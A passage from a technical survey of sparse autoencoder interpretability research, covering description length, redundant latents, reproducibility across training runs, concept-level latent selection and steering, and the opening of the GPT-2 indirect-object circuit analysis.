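| 131,072 | 32 | 17 | 800 |
| 1,048,576 | 30 | 20 | 840 |

The first widening saves eight latents at 22 bits each and adds 3 bits to the names of the other 32, a net saving of 80 bits. The second saves only two latents, and the longer names add more bits than this saves. The sender must also transmit the decoder, but only once. With 768 numbers per direction, as in GPT-2 small, the extra directions in the middle dictionary take about 705 million bits at 8 bits per number. The saving of 80 bits per token adds up to that after about 9 million tokens, far fewer than researchers normally use to train an SAE.

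The formula gives an upper bound. For example, it counts bits for the order in which the sender lists the active latents, although the order carries no information. Removing those bits lowers the three description lengths to about 721, 682 and 732 bits. The middle dictionary still has the shortest, but the narrowest dictionary's is now shorter than the widest's, so small differences in description length depend on the choice of code.

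Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7-bit coefficients needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text would need about 2,000 bits just to identify the active latent. The comparison slightly favors the SAE because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance.

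### Latents that people can understand separately

A short code can still be unreadable. If latents interacted arbitrarily inside the decoder, nobody could interpret one without knowing the values of the others, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several latents together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. An ordinary SAE decoder meets this requirement because it only adds vectors. They also allow trees of parent and child latents, as in the later Tree SAE.

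Additivity makes the cost easier to refine, because the total is the sum of what each latent costs. A latent that is simply on or off, and is on with probability $p$, costs on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Suppose two features each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. Two latents cost 0.94 bits. Adding a third latent for the combination, and reserving the first two for cases where their feature occurs alone, lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the cost to 0.95 bits. If the features instead occur together on 8% of tokens, the version with three latents costs only 0.69 bits. L0 favours the split in both cases, while description length favours it only when the features occur together often enough.

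Description length is less useful against absorption. In the earlier example, 25% of tokens start with S, including the 5% that are "short". Separate on-off latents for the two features take 1.10 bits per token, and the absorbed pair takes 1.01. A tree takes 0.99, because the sender transmits the state of the "short" latent only when the S latent is on. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this kind of saving to argue for hierarchical SAEs. But the tree averages 0.30 active latents per token, compared with 0.25 for the absorbed pair. If each active latent also needs an 8-bit coefficient, the tree needs 0.4 more bits per token for coefficients than the absorbed pair, which then has the shortest description again.

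They trained SAEs with different widths and values of L0 to the same error on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, then rounded the coefficients to about 5 bits and added up the entropies. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits. Wide SAEs with a low L0 learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. The result's appeal rests on a visual judgement that strokes are the right parts, and nobody can inspect a language model's latents in the same way. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training many SAEs to keep one.

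Even a perfect count of bits may not single out one dictionary. Two dictionaries with the same width, L0 and error have the same description length under the rough formula, even if their latents differ. Accounting for entropy can sometimes distinguish them. If each dictionary activates one of four latents per token, identifying the active latent takes 2 bits on average when all four are used equally, but 1.75 bits when they are used on 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of tokens. But if activations spread evenly in all directions within a plane, rotating the latents in that plane changes each of them without changing the error or the description length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises researchers to present SAE latents as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

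*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) suggests another way to estimate the right L0, using the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions. When L0 is too low or too high, latents mix several correlated features, which raises this similarity. In toy models with known features, the similarity was lowest at the correct L0.

### Looking for duplicates

A few thousand near-copies would hardly change an average over 134 million pairs, so researchers who want to find duplicates usually count the pairs above a similarity threshold. The result depends heavily on the threshold, so *Beyond SAEs* (2026) repeats the count at cosine similarities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. It leaves out dead latents and groups the others so that every pair in a group passes the threshold. Simply linking similar pairs could put dissimilar latents in the same group. For example, three directions in a plane at 0, 40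 and 80 degrees have a cosine similarity of 0.77 between neighbours but only 0.17 between the outer two. The usable share of the dictionary is the share of latents that are neither dead nor duplicated.

All these counts compare decoder directions, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains why. If two latents had the same encoder direction and were active on the same tokens, training could merge them into one latent that adds both decoder vectors, which would give the same reconstruction with fewer active latents. Two latents with the same decoder direction may be active on different tokens. Merging them would then not reduce the number of active latents per token, so these duplicates can survive training. Encoder directions are also a poor guide to meaning, because activations cluster around a common average direction and a latent that should be inactive on most tokens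 needs an encoder direction nearly perpendicular to that average.

As a check, Zhang and Wang compared the written explanations of pairs of latents. Pairs with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.42. This supports the measure, though there are plenty of exceptions.

Their audit covered more than 600 SAEs of seven designs. They ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on a token, and counted a pair as redundant if its decoder similarity was at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant pairs per latent as the whole dictionary. In standard ReLU SAEs, 26.1% of the ten most dominant latents and 20.5% of the top hundred belonged to a redundant pair. The top ten contained 4.7 redundant pairs on average. But 26.1% of ten is only two or three latents,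 which can form at most three pairs, so a minority of SAEs with large clusters of near-copies must account for much of the total.

Dominant latents were also slightly harder to explain. Zhang and Wang gave a language model the explanation of a latent and three text examples, and asked it to rank the examples by how strongly they activated the latent. The model ranked them correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, while guessing would succeed one time in six. The gap was largest for Batch TopK and TopK, at 5.9 and 5.1 percentage points. Gated and JumpReLU had no significant gap, but Zhang and Wang caution that this may be due to their high L0. In 17 of the 18 combinations of width and design that they trained on GPT-2 small, activation was more concentrated when sparsity was stricter, so lowering L0 may partly just shift activation onto a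 few large latents.

Some duplicate latents push the output in about the same direction but are active in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. One example is a pair in an SAE with about 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M, a small open language model. One latent is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their encoder similarity is 0.21 and their decoder similarity is 0.74. On the test text, one was active 316 times and the other 57 times, but they were active on the same token only 7 times, so they would appear unrelated if measured by co-activation. Zhang and Wang then added each latent's direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both directions raised the score of the same target word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their effects on the output were almost parallel.

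Whether the two latents are redundant depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know what changes the output could treat them as one, but merging them would lose the distinction between "the" and "whose". In a broader check across SAEs, only 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder directions were sharded in this sense, meaning they were active in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one latent was active mostly on tokens where the other was also active, which is compatible with absorption.

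### Distilling a core of 197

The audit measures redundancy but doesn't choose which latents to keep. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to find a small core of latents that remains useful when the rest of the dictionary is retrained. They started with a published Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE has about 65,000 latents, arranged in nested dictionaries.

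The relevance score is a version of gradient times activation. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the model's next-word prediction loss with respect to the activation vector at token $u$, $a_{u,j}$ the activation of latent $j$ there, and $\bar d_j$ its decoder direction scaled to length 1. The latent's score on that token is

$$|a_{u,j}\,(g_u\cdot \bar d_j)|.$$

The overall score $A_j$ is the 99th percentile of these values over the sampled tokens. Martin-Linares and Ling chose a high percentile because most values are tiny and a few are very large. A high percentile picks out latents that matter strongly on many tokens, and unlike a maximum, it can't be decided by a single extreme token. But a latent active on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero, however important it is on those tokens. In their main runs, an average of 320 out of about 65,000 latents are active on each token, so a typical latent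 is active on only about 0.5% of tokens. The score therefore selects for frequency as well as influence. It also ignores the sign, so a latent that makes predictions worse can score as high as one that improves them.

Next, they sort the candidates by $A_j$ and keep the smallest set whose scores add up to at least 90% of the total. With scores of 50, 30, 12 and 8, they would keep the first three. The candidates are the current core and the smallest nested dictionary, not all 65,000 latents.

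They then train a new SAE on 500 million tokens. It keeps only the core's encoder directions, which stay frozen. The decoder, the encoder biases and all other latents start from random values. The sparsity limit applies only to latents outside the core. After training, they score the candidates again and select a new core. They run this cycle seven times, and 197 latents are in both of the last two cores.

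That overlap is weaker evidence than seven independent discoveries would be. The sixth core was frozen into the seventh SAE, so its 197 surviving members only had to score highly after one more round of training, not emerge again from random starting weights. Freezing a latent's encoder direction also fixes only part of its behaviour, because its threshold and the vector it adds can still change. Martin-Linares and Ling acknowledge this.

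A control SAE had a frozen core of the same size but with random directions. Training drove the activity of the random core towards zero, while the distilled core stayed in use. This shows only that the 197 directions are better than random ones. A harder test would compare them with 197 frequently active latents from the original SAE.

The results also depended on the settings. In shorter trials of four cycles, a substantial part of the core carried over from one cycle to the next only when the limit was 160 or 320 active latents. With limits of 20 to 80, few latents survived, and with 640 the reconstruction collapsed after the first cycle. The 90% threshold is also a compromise, since keeping more latents continued to improve reconstruction, although 90% did almost as well as keeping them all.

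To test the core, Martin-Linares and Ling trained new SAEs around it, with limits from 20 to 640 active latents, and compared them with existing SAEs on SAEBench. The new SAEs matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures. The clearest gains were on absorption and on RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change one attribute, such as a city's country, without changing others. But scores for automatically written explanations dropped sharply at the lowest limits. The main comparison favors the new SAEs because their active core latents don't count toward the limit. Overall trends were similar in a second version that did count them.

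The coverage rule doesn't account for redundancy between pairs of latents. Suppose four candidates score 40, 40, 15 and 5, and the first two are copies. The rule keeps both copies and the third candidate, because it needs all three to reach 90. The mRMR rule would penalise the second copy for its overlap with the first. Martin-Linares and Ling call the core directions non-redundant because sparse training produced them, but don't report measuring their redundancy. Zhang and Wang's audit gives a reason to doubt the claim, because the dominant latents that such a score tends to favour have the most near-copies. So 197 is not the size of a minimal dictionary, and every SAE in the comparison still has about 65,000 other latents.

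### Whether separate training runs find the same latents

A core is most useful if it reflects the network rather than one SAE training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much latents vary between runs by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

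Two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The share of latents with a match rose only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in one SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap decreased with wider dictionaries and increased with longer training.

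Many of the unshared latents had good explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, but its alignment with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful, and a core distilled from that run can't include them.

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic result for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, with an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.80 over the best one-to-one pairing. This doesn't necessarily contradict the lower figures, because the average can be high even when many latents are unmatched. If 60% of latents had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.575, the average would be 0.80 although 40% fell below the 0.7 threshold.

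The two papers disagree about which design is more consistent. Song and colleagues prove that TopK SAEs must find the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if they reconstruct the data perfectly and no two sparse combinations of latents produce the same vector. On artificial data with 16 features, TopK recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for a standard SAE. But the researchers had given TopK the correct width and number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. On real activations, Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK.

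A larger experiment supports them on this point. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a latent with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. They then compared designs, calling a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

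| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU and TopK SAEs in the second and third rows have nearly equal error. With 8-bit coefficients, the rough formula gives 2,002 bits per token for the ReLU SAE and 704 for the TopK SAE. Choosing by description length would therefore favor the TopK SAE, even though its dictionary is less reproducible.

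More training data helps, but in this setting it doesn't remove the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues still found about 8% of TopK latents unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses Paulo and Belrose's strict test to compare Gemma-2-2B SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Between 5 million and 50 million training tokens, the share of matching latents rose from 2.2% to 28.9% for Batch TopK and from 28.4% to 47.3% for ReLU. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score is no evidence that training has settled on particular latents. In two of the paper's three example matched pairs, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely with different starting weights, so the runs probably shared starting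 weights, and runs with separate seeds might agree even less.

The training text also affects how many latents SAEs share across seeds. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on text generated by the model itself. For Pythia 2.8B, the pairs shared 29% of their latents, compared with 13% when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. But in five other models, the model's own text had no consistent advantage over ordinary web text and usually did slightly worse.

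The unstable latents, those that fail to reappear, seem to matter less individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable latents and groups of unstable latents four times as large, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Many unstable latents respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

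Taken together, though, the unstable latents of one SAE span nearly the same lower-dimensional subspace of the activations as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently. For such features, groups of directions like those in SASA would make better units than single latents.

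Latents can also be selected by how likely they are to reappear across independent SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several such SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Unlike the coverage rule behind the 197-latent core, this procedure checks candidates for redundancy, but it still produces a full-size dictionary. To test whether the core reappears, researchers would have to repeat the seven cycles from several different starting SAEs and count how many of the 197 directions come back.

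## Choosing a few latents to stand for one concept

Researchers sometimes distil a core set of latents from a whole dictionary without a particular concept in mind. More often, they start with a concept, such as French text or pictures of frogs, and look for the few latents that represent it. They may want to detect the concept in an activation, remove it from the model's output, or add it to the output. The best latents for one purpose can be poor for another.

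### Sparse probing

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes for more than 100 features on the neurons of seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use at most $k$ neurons.

How accuracy changes with $k$ is evidence of how a network stores a concept. Suppose a probe on all neurons is right 96% of the time. If the best single neuron reaches 95%, the concept may have a dedicated neuron. If the best neuron reaches 60% and the best eight reach 95%, the concept is spread over several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers tended to use combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context, such as the language of the text.

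A neuron that looks dedicated to one concept may also respond to inputs that the test data doesn't contain. Eight neurons could jointly encode one concept, or each could detect a different kind of example.

A sparse probe also looks for the unit that best predicts a concept, which may not be the unit most specific to it. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, studied the neurons of TabPFN, a network for tabular data, on hospital emergency records. They measured each neuron's mutual information with each diagnosis, and its selectivity, which is one diagnosis's share of the neuron's total over all diagnoses. For example, a neuron with mutual information of 0.30 for heart failure and 0.20 for obesity has a selectivity of 0.6 for heart failure. A neuron with 0.05 for heart failure and zero for the other diagnoses has a selectivity of 1, but predicts heart failure less well.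 In their study, sparse probes missed the most selective pairs of neurons and diagnoses. However, selectivity depends on which diagnoses are included, so adding more could lower the second neuron's selectivity.

### ESSI: the smallest set that passes a test

In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) applies sparse probing to SAE latents in SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates an image from a text prompt in one step. The SAE has 5,120 latents and encodes the activation at each patch of a grid over the image. For each of 20 objects, Baker generates 25 images and uses a segmentation model to mark which patches show the object.

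ESSI first ranks the latents. Let $\mu_i(c)$ be latent $i$'s average activation on patches showing object $c$, and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ its average on patches showing the other objects. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)}-\frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}.$$

A latent with 6% of the total activation on frogs and 1% on other objects scores 0.05.

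The second step decides how many latents to keep. A logistic regression uses the top $k$ latents to separate patches inside the object from patches outside it in the same images. ESSI looks for the smallest $k$, up to 64, at which the regression's accuracy on held-out images is at least 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all latents. If the full probe reaches 96%, the target is 91.2%.

The two steps use different comparisons, which helps exclude latents that are too general. A latent for "any object in the foreground" might separate frogs from their background almost perfectly. But it is about as active on bears as on frogs, so it gets a low score and probably never enters the list.

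Baker tested the selected latents by editing images. To remove an object, the edit rescales its latents, usually by a negative factor. The removal score averages the share of target images in which a classifier no longer recognises the object and the share of other images in which it still recognises the correct object. Leaving the images unedited therefore scores about 0.5. To insert an object, the edit adds the latents' decoder directions in the region of a different object. The insertion score is the change in the classifier's raw score for the new object divided by the average change for the other 19 objects. It uses absolute changes, so a drop in the new object's score counts as much as a rise.

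The strength of an edit can be set by a probe on the raw activations, which requires no new images, or by a search that generates images at several strengths. The table compares ESSI with two sparse-probing algorithms from Gurnee and colleagues and with SAeUron, an earlier method that generates images to choose the number of latents.

| Method | Removal, probe strength | Removal, searched strength | Insertion, probe strength | Insertion, searched strength | Operations to select |
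|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.99 | 2.64 | 27.8 trillion |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.48 | 2.52 | 27.8 trillion |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.86 | 1.88 | 27.9 trillion |
| SAeUron | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.59 | 2.48 | 250,000 trillion |

SAeUron needs so much computation because it tries 56 combinations of set size and strength on 980 prompts each, or nearly 55,000 images per object. ESSI's selection needs about 9,000 times fewer operations. However, ESSI gets its best scores by also searching for the strength, which takes another 30,600 trillion operations. With that search included, ESSI needs only about eight times fewer operations than SAeUron, whose total already includes the search. All the results come from a single random seed, so small differences between methods mean little.

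### Does accuracy always rise with k?

ESSI finds $k$ by binary search, which takes about six fits instead of up to 64. The search is only guaranteed to find the smallest passing $k$ if accuracy never falls as $k$ grows.

Accuracy can fall as latents are added. An extra latent can help on the training images, perhaps because it responds to a background that many of them share, but hurt on new ones. The held-out set has only five images per object, so accuracy could also rise or fall by chance. Suppose the target is 91.2% and accuracy levels off close to it, at 91.3% with three latents and 91.1% with 32. If the search tests 32 latents, it misses the target and rules out 32 or fewer. It then returns at least 33 latents, even though three would meet the target.

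Unless the search ends at the upper limit, it returns a $k$ that has passed the test, so this mistake can make the set too large but not too weak by this standard. Baker logs every $k$ that the search tries so that others can check the assumption, but doesn't publish the logs or the chosen values. Testing $k=1,2,3$ and so on until one passes would remove the need for the assumption. This would probably add little to the total computation, since even the more elaborate optimal sparse probing takes almost the same amount as ESSI.

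The scores give some indirect evidence that many of the sets are small. ESSI and optimal sparse probing have identical insertion scores on six of the 20 objects, at the strength set by the probe. They almost certainly chose the same latents for those six objects, and optimal sparse probing never uses more than eight latents. All four methods in the table have the same score on frogs, rabbits and waterfalls.

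Plain accuracy is also lenient for small objects. If an object covers 10% of the patches, a probe that always predicts "outside" is right 90% of the time. If the full probe reaches 94%, the target is 89.3%, so a probe on a single useless latent would pass. Averaging the accuracy on patches inside the object with the accuracy on patches outside it would fix this.

### When a ranked list fills with near-copies

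ESSI scores each latent separately, so two near-copies both rank highly. If the probe needs the first and third latents on the list, it also has to include the second, even if that is a near-copy of the first. Zhang and Wang's audit suggests this could happen often, because ESSI's score is a difference between shares of activation, and the latents with the largest shares had the most near-copies.

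*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) also ranks latents one by one, but for concepts with many members, such as animals and countries. It scores each latent by the Matthews correlation between the latent's activations and a label for whether the input is about the concept. For a latent that is either on or off, this is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It then keeps the top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 latents.

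Consider 100 prompts about animals and 100 about other things:

| Latent | Active on animal prompts | Active on other prompts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General "animal" latent | 90 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Near-copy of it | 88 | 6 | 0.82 |
| "Reptile" latent | 10 | 0 | 0.23 |

If the animals fall into ten groups of equal size, ten latents like the last one would together classify every prompt correctly, but each ranks far below the copy. A top-$k$ list therefore fills with near-copies when the dictionary has several versions of a general latent and the remaining information is spread over narrow ones. Absorption creates the same situation, since a latent for "short" fixes one of the gaps in "starts with S" but correlates very weakly with the letter.

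Appapogu and colleagues tested such sets by steering, or changing a model's activations to influence its output. They sampled random points from the space that the chosen decoder directions span, moved the model's activation towards each point and had another language model score the resulting text from 0 to 2. Text scores higher if it is fluent, follows the instruction and covers many members of the concept. On Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, the SAE sets scored 0.99 and the best method scored 1.59.

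That gap doesn't fairly measure the ranking rule, because the best methods sampled around the average activation for the concept, whereas the SAE sets sampled around zero. Sampling around the average in random directions scored 1.39 on the same model. A fair test would centre the SAE samples on the same average and change only the rule for choosing latents.

### Rules that account for overlap

Greedy addition starts with the best single latent, then repeatedly adds the one that most improves a probe on the latents already chosen. In the animal example, a near-copy of the first latent that makes almost the same mistakes would add little, so the reptile latent could enter second. Minimum redundancy maximum relevance approximates this with pairwise scores instead of new probes. For ESSI's dictionary, choosing three latents greedily would take 15,357 probes, or 147 if the search were limited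 to 50 promising candidates.

L1-penalised regression fits all the weights at once by minimising

$$\|y-\sum_i w_i z_i\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|,$$

where $y$ is the label and $z_i$ the activation of latent $i$. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. If two latents are exact copies and the fit needs a total weight of 1, giving it all to one of them costs the same as splitting it. If one copy is slightly better, it usually takes most or all of the weight. The selection is therefore short but can change with small changes in the data.

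A penalty on squared weights has the opposite effect on copies. The squares of two weights of 0.5 add up to 0.5, while those of 1 and 0 add up to 1, so this penalty is lower when both copies are kept. Adaptive thresholding uses a mixture of the two penalties. Baker's version starts with 64 latents, fits the weights, keeps the latents with the largest weights and repeats. The absolute-value penalty makes up 10% of the mixture at the start and 90% at the end. Copies may therefore share their weight in the early rounds, which can lower their rank. If four copies share a weight of 2, each has 0.5 and ranks below an unrelated latent with 0.6, even though the copies matter more together.

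Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of $k$ latents jointly. Fifty candidates have about 537 million subsets of size eight, so it uses an optimisation method that rules out many subsets without fitting them, with a limit of 60 seconds for each $k$. It still picks the candidates by ranking latents individually, which can exclude a latent that is useful only in combination with others.

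In Baker's tests, accounting for overlap gave no clear advantage. ESSI's simple ranking matched or beat optimal sparse probing on every average in the table. This may be because the sets were small, since overlap can't matter in a set with only one latent.

### The smallest contribution instead of the average

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, propose a stricter test for redundancy. It starts from the Shapley value, which is a feature's average contribution over every order of adding the features. In their example, $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ influences the outcome directly. Each step adds independent noise with variance 1. Adding $X_1$ first reduces the prediction error by 1, but adding it after $X_2$ or $X_3$ has no effect. Since $X_1$ comes first in a third of the orders, its Shapley value is 1/3, even though it is redundant once the others are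 available.

MinShap takes each feature's minimum contribution instead of its average. The minimum contributions of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 0, 0 and 1, so only $X_3$ remains. The method relies on null monotonicity, the condition that a feature that contributes nothing to a set also contributes nothing to any larger set.

For SAE latents, Zheng and Raskutti define the contribution by masking. They set every latent outside a set $S$ to zero, decode the rest and run the remaining layers. Latent $j$'s contribution is the change in the output when it is added to $S$. They expect the condition to hold approximately because the decoder adds latents together, but warn that interactions could violate it. They leave experiments on neural networks to future work.

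Latents are likely to interact because the layers after the decoder are nonlinear. For example, each input of an AND gate has a minimum contribution of zero, so MinShap would discard both inputs even though the output depends on both.

Duplicate latents cause a different failure, even when the condition holds. If two latents are identical and either is enough, each adds nothing once the other is included, so MinShap discards both. The proof that this kind of test finds the smallest sufficient set assumes there is only one such set, but here there are at least two, because either latent could be used. A safer procedure would remove one latent at a time and recompute the contributions after each removal.

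### Latents that detect and latents that produce

If the goal is only to recognise a concept, latents may not be needed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including cases with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data. SAE probes performed better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. A short list of latents may still be easier to interpret than a dense probe.

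The smallest set of latents that detects a concept can be too small to remove it. If two latents are near-copies, one is redundant for a classifier, but if an edit suppresses only one, the other may continue to write the concept into the activation. This may be one reason why SAeUron, which bases the set size on edited images, had the best removal scores.

Latents chosen to distinguish a concept can do little to remove it. ESSI's latents for "human" were chosen to separate people from their surroundings, but editing them hardly changed the images. Their removal score was 0.51 with either way of setting the strength, barely better than doing nothing, while SAeUron reached 0.87 with a searched strength.

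Latents can also remove a concept well but insert it poorly. When probes set the edit strengths, ESSI's latents for frogs, horses, jellyfish and sandwiches all had removal scores of at least 0.98. But their insertion scores were below 1, meaning that the edit changed the classifier's score for the intended object less than it changed the average score for the others. Removing a frog may require disrupting only one necessary part of it, while creating one requires all of them.

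Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, make a similar distinction for language models between input features, which respond to a recognisable pattern in the text, and output features, which have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. Few latents scored highly as both, and discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

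Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, give the formula for the output score. It starts with a set $M$ of tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes, and computes

$$P(M)=\left(1-\frac{\text{best rank in }M}{\text{vocabulary size}}\right)\times\text{highest probability in }M.$$

The output score is the increase in $P(M)$ when one amplifies the latent. A "frog" latent that raises the probability of "frog" from almost zero to 0.3, and makes it the most likely token, scores about 0.3. A latent that only detects frogs scores near zero.

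Wang and colleagues then tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well a language model could use a latent's description to predict which texts activate that latent. To steer, they added a latent's direction to the model's activation, and a judge rated how well the resulting text expressed the concept and followed the instruction, and how fluent it was.

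The SAEs' rankings by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among those with 520 or more active latents per token.

Their own selection rule measures how much amplifying a latent changes the negative log-probability of the model's most likely next token. If the top token's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.7, its negative log-probability falls from 0.92 to 0.36, a change of $-0.56$. They rank latents by the absolute size of this change, test groups of them for steering and keep the best group for each SAE.

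| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The scores range from 0 to 2, so even the selected latents steer fairly poorly on average. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but this is the difference in percentage points between the two methods' gains over no selection. Compared directly, the new rule's scores are 41%, 37% and 13% higher. Wang and colleagues also describe the advantage as consistent across SAE designs, but the output score did better in three of their 15 combinations of model and design. Some of the gain may come from picking the best of several groups by their steering scores.

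The confidence rule can't find the latents for a named concept, because a latent for frogs and one for legal language can change the model's confidence equally. It could, however, filter a list that ESSI or a sparse probe has already produced.

After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict steering among the most useful latents. But they kept each SAE's original interpretability score, which describes its latents in general, and compared it with the steering score of only the selected latents. To find out whether the latents that steer best are harder to interpret, they would have to measure the interpretability of the selected latents.

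## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: faithful, complete and minimal

Latents that detect or steer a concept don't show how the model computes its answer. To show that, researchers need a circuit and a way to judge whether it includes the right components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) presented a circuit for one grammatical task in GPT-2 small and defined faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria for checking it. Later research on circuits has adapted these criteria.

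### The task and the heads

The task is to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, here the score of "Mary" minus that of "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. At that value, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

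One way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output and found attention heads that do roughly this. Their method, path patching, replaces a head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along paths that reach a chosen target without passing through another head. If the logit difference falls, the head's direct connection to the target matters. The first target is the model's output, which identifies the heads that write the answer, and those heads then become the next target.

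GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the circuit contains 26 of them:

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first and signal the repetition |
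| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Replace the name movers if these are knocked out |

Further experiments tested these roles. For example, the S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and its position. Reversing only the identity signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name.

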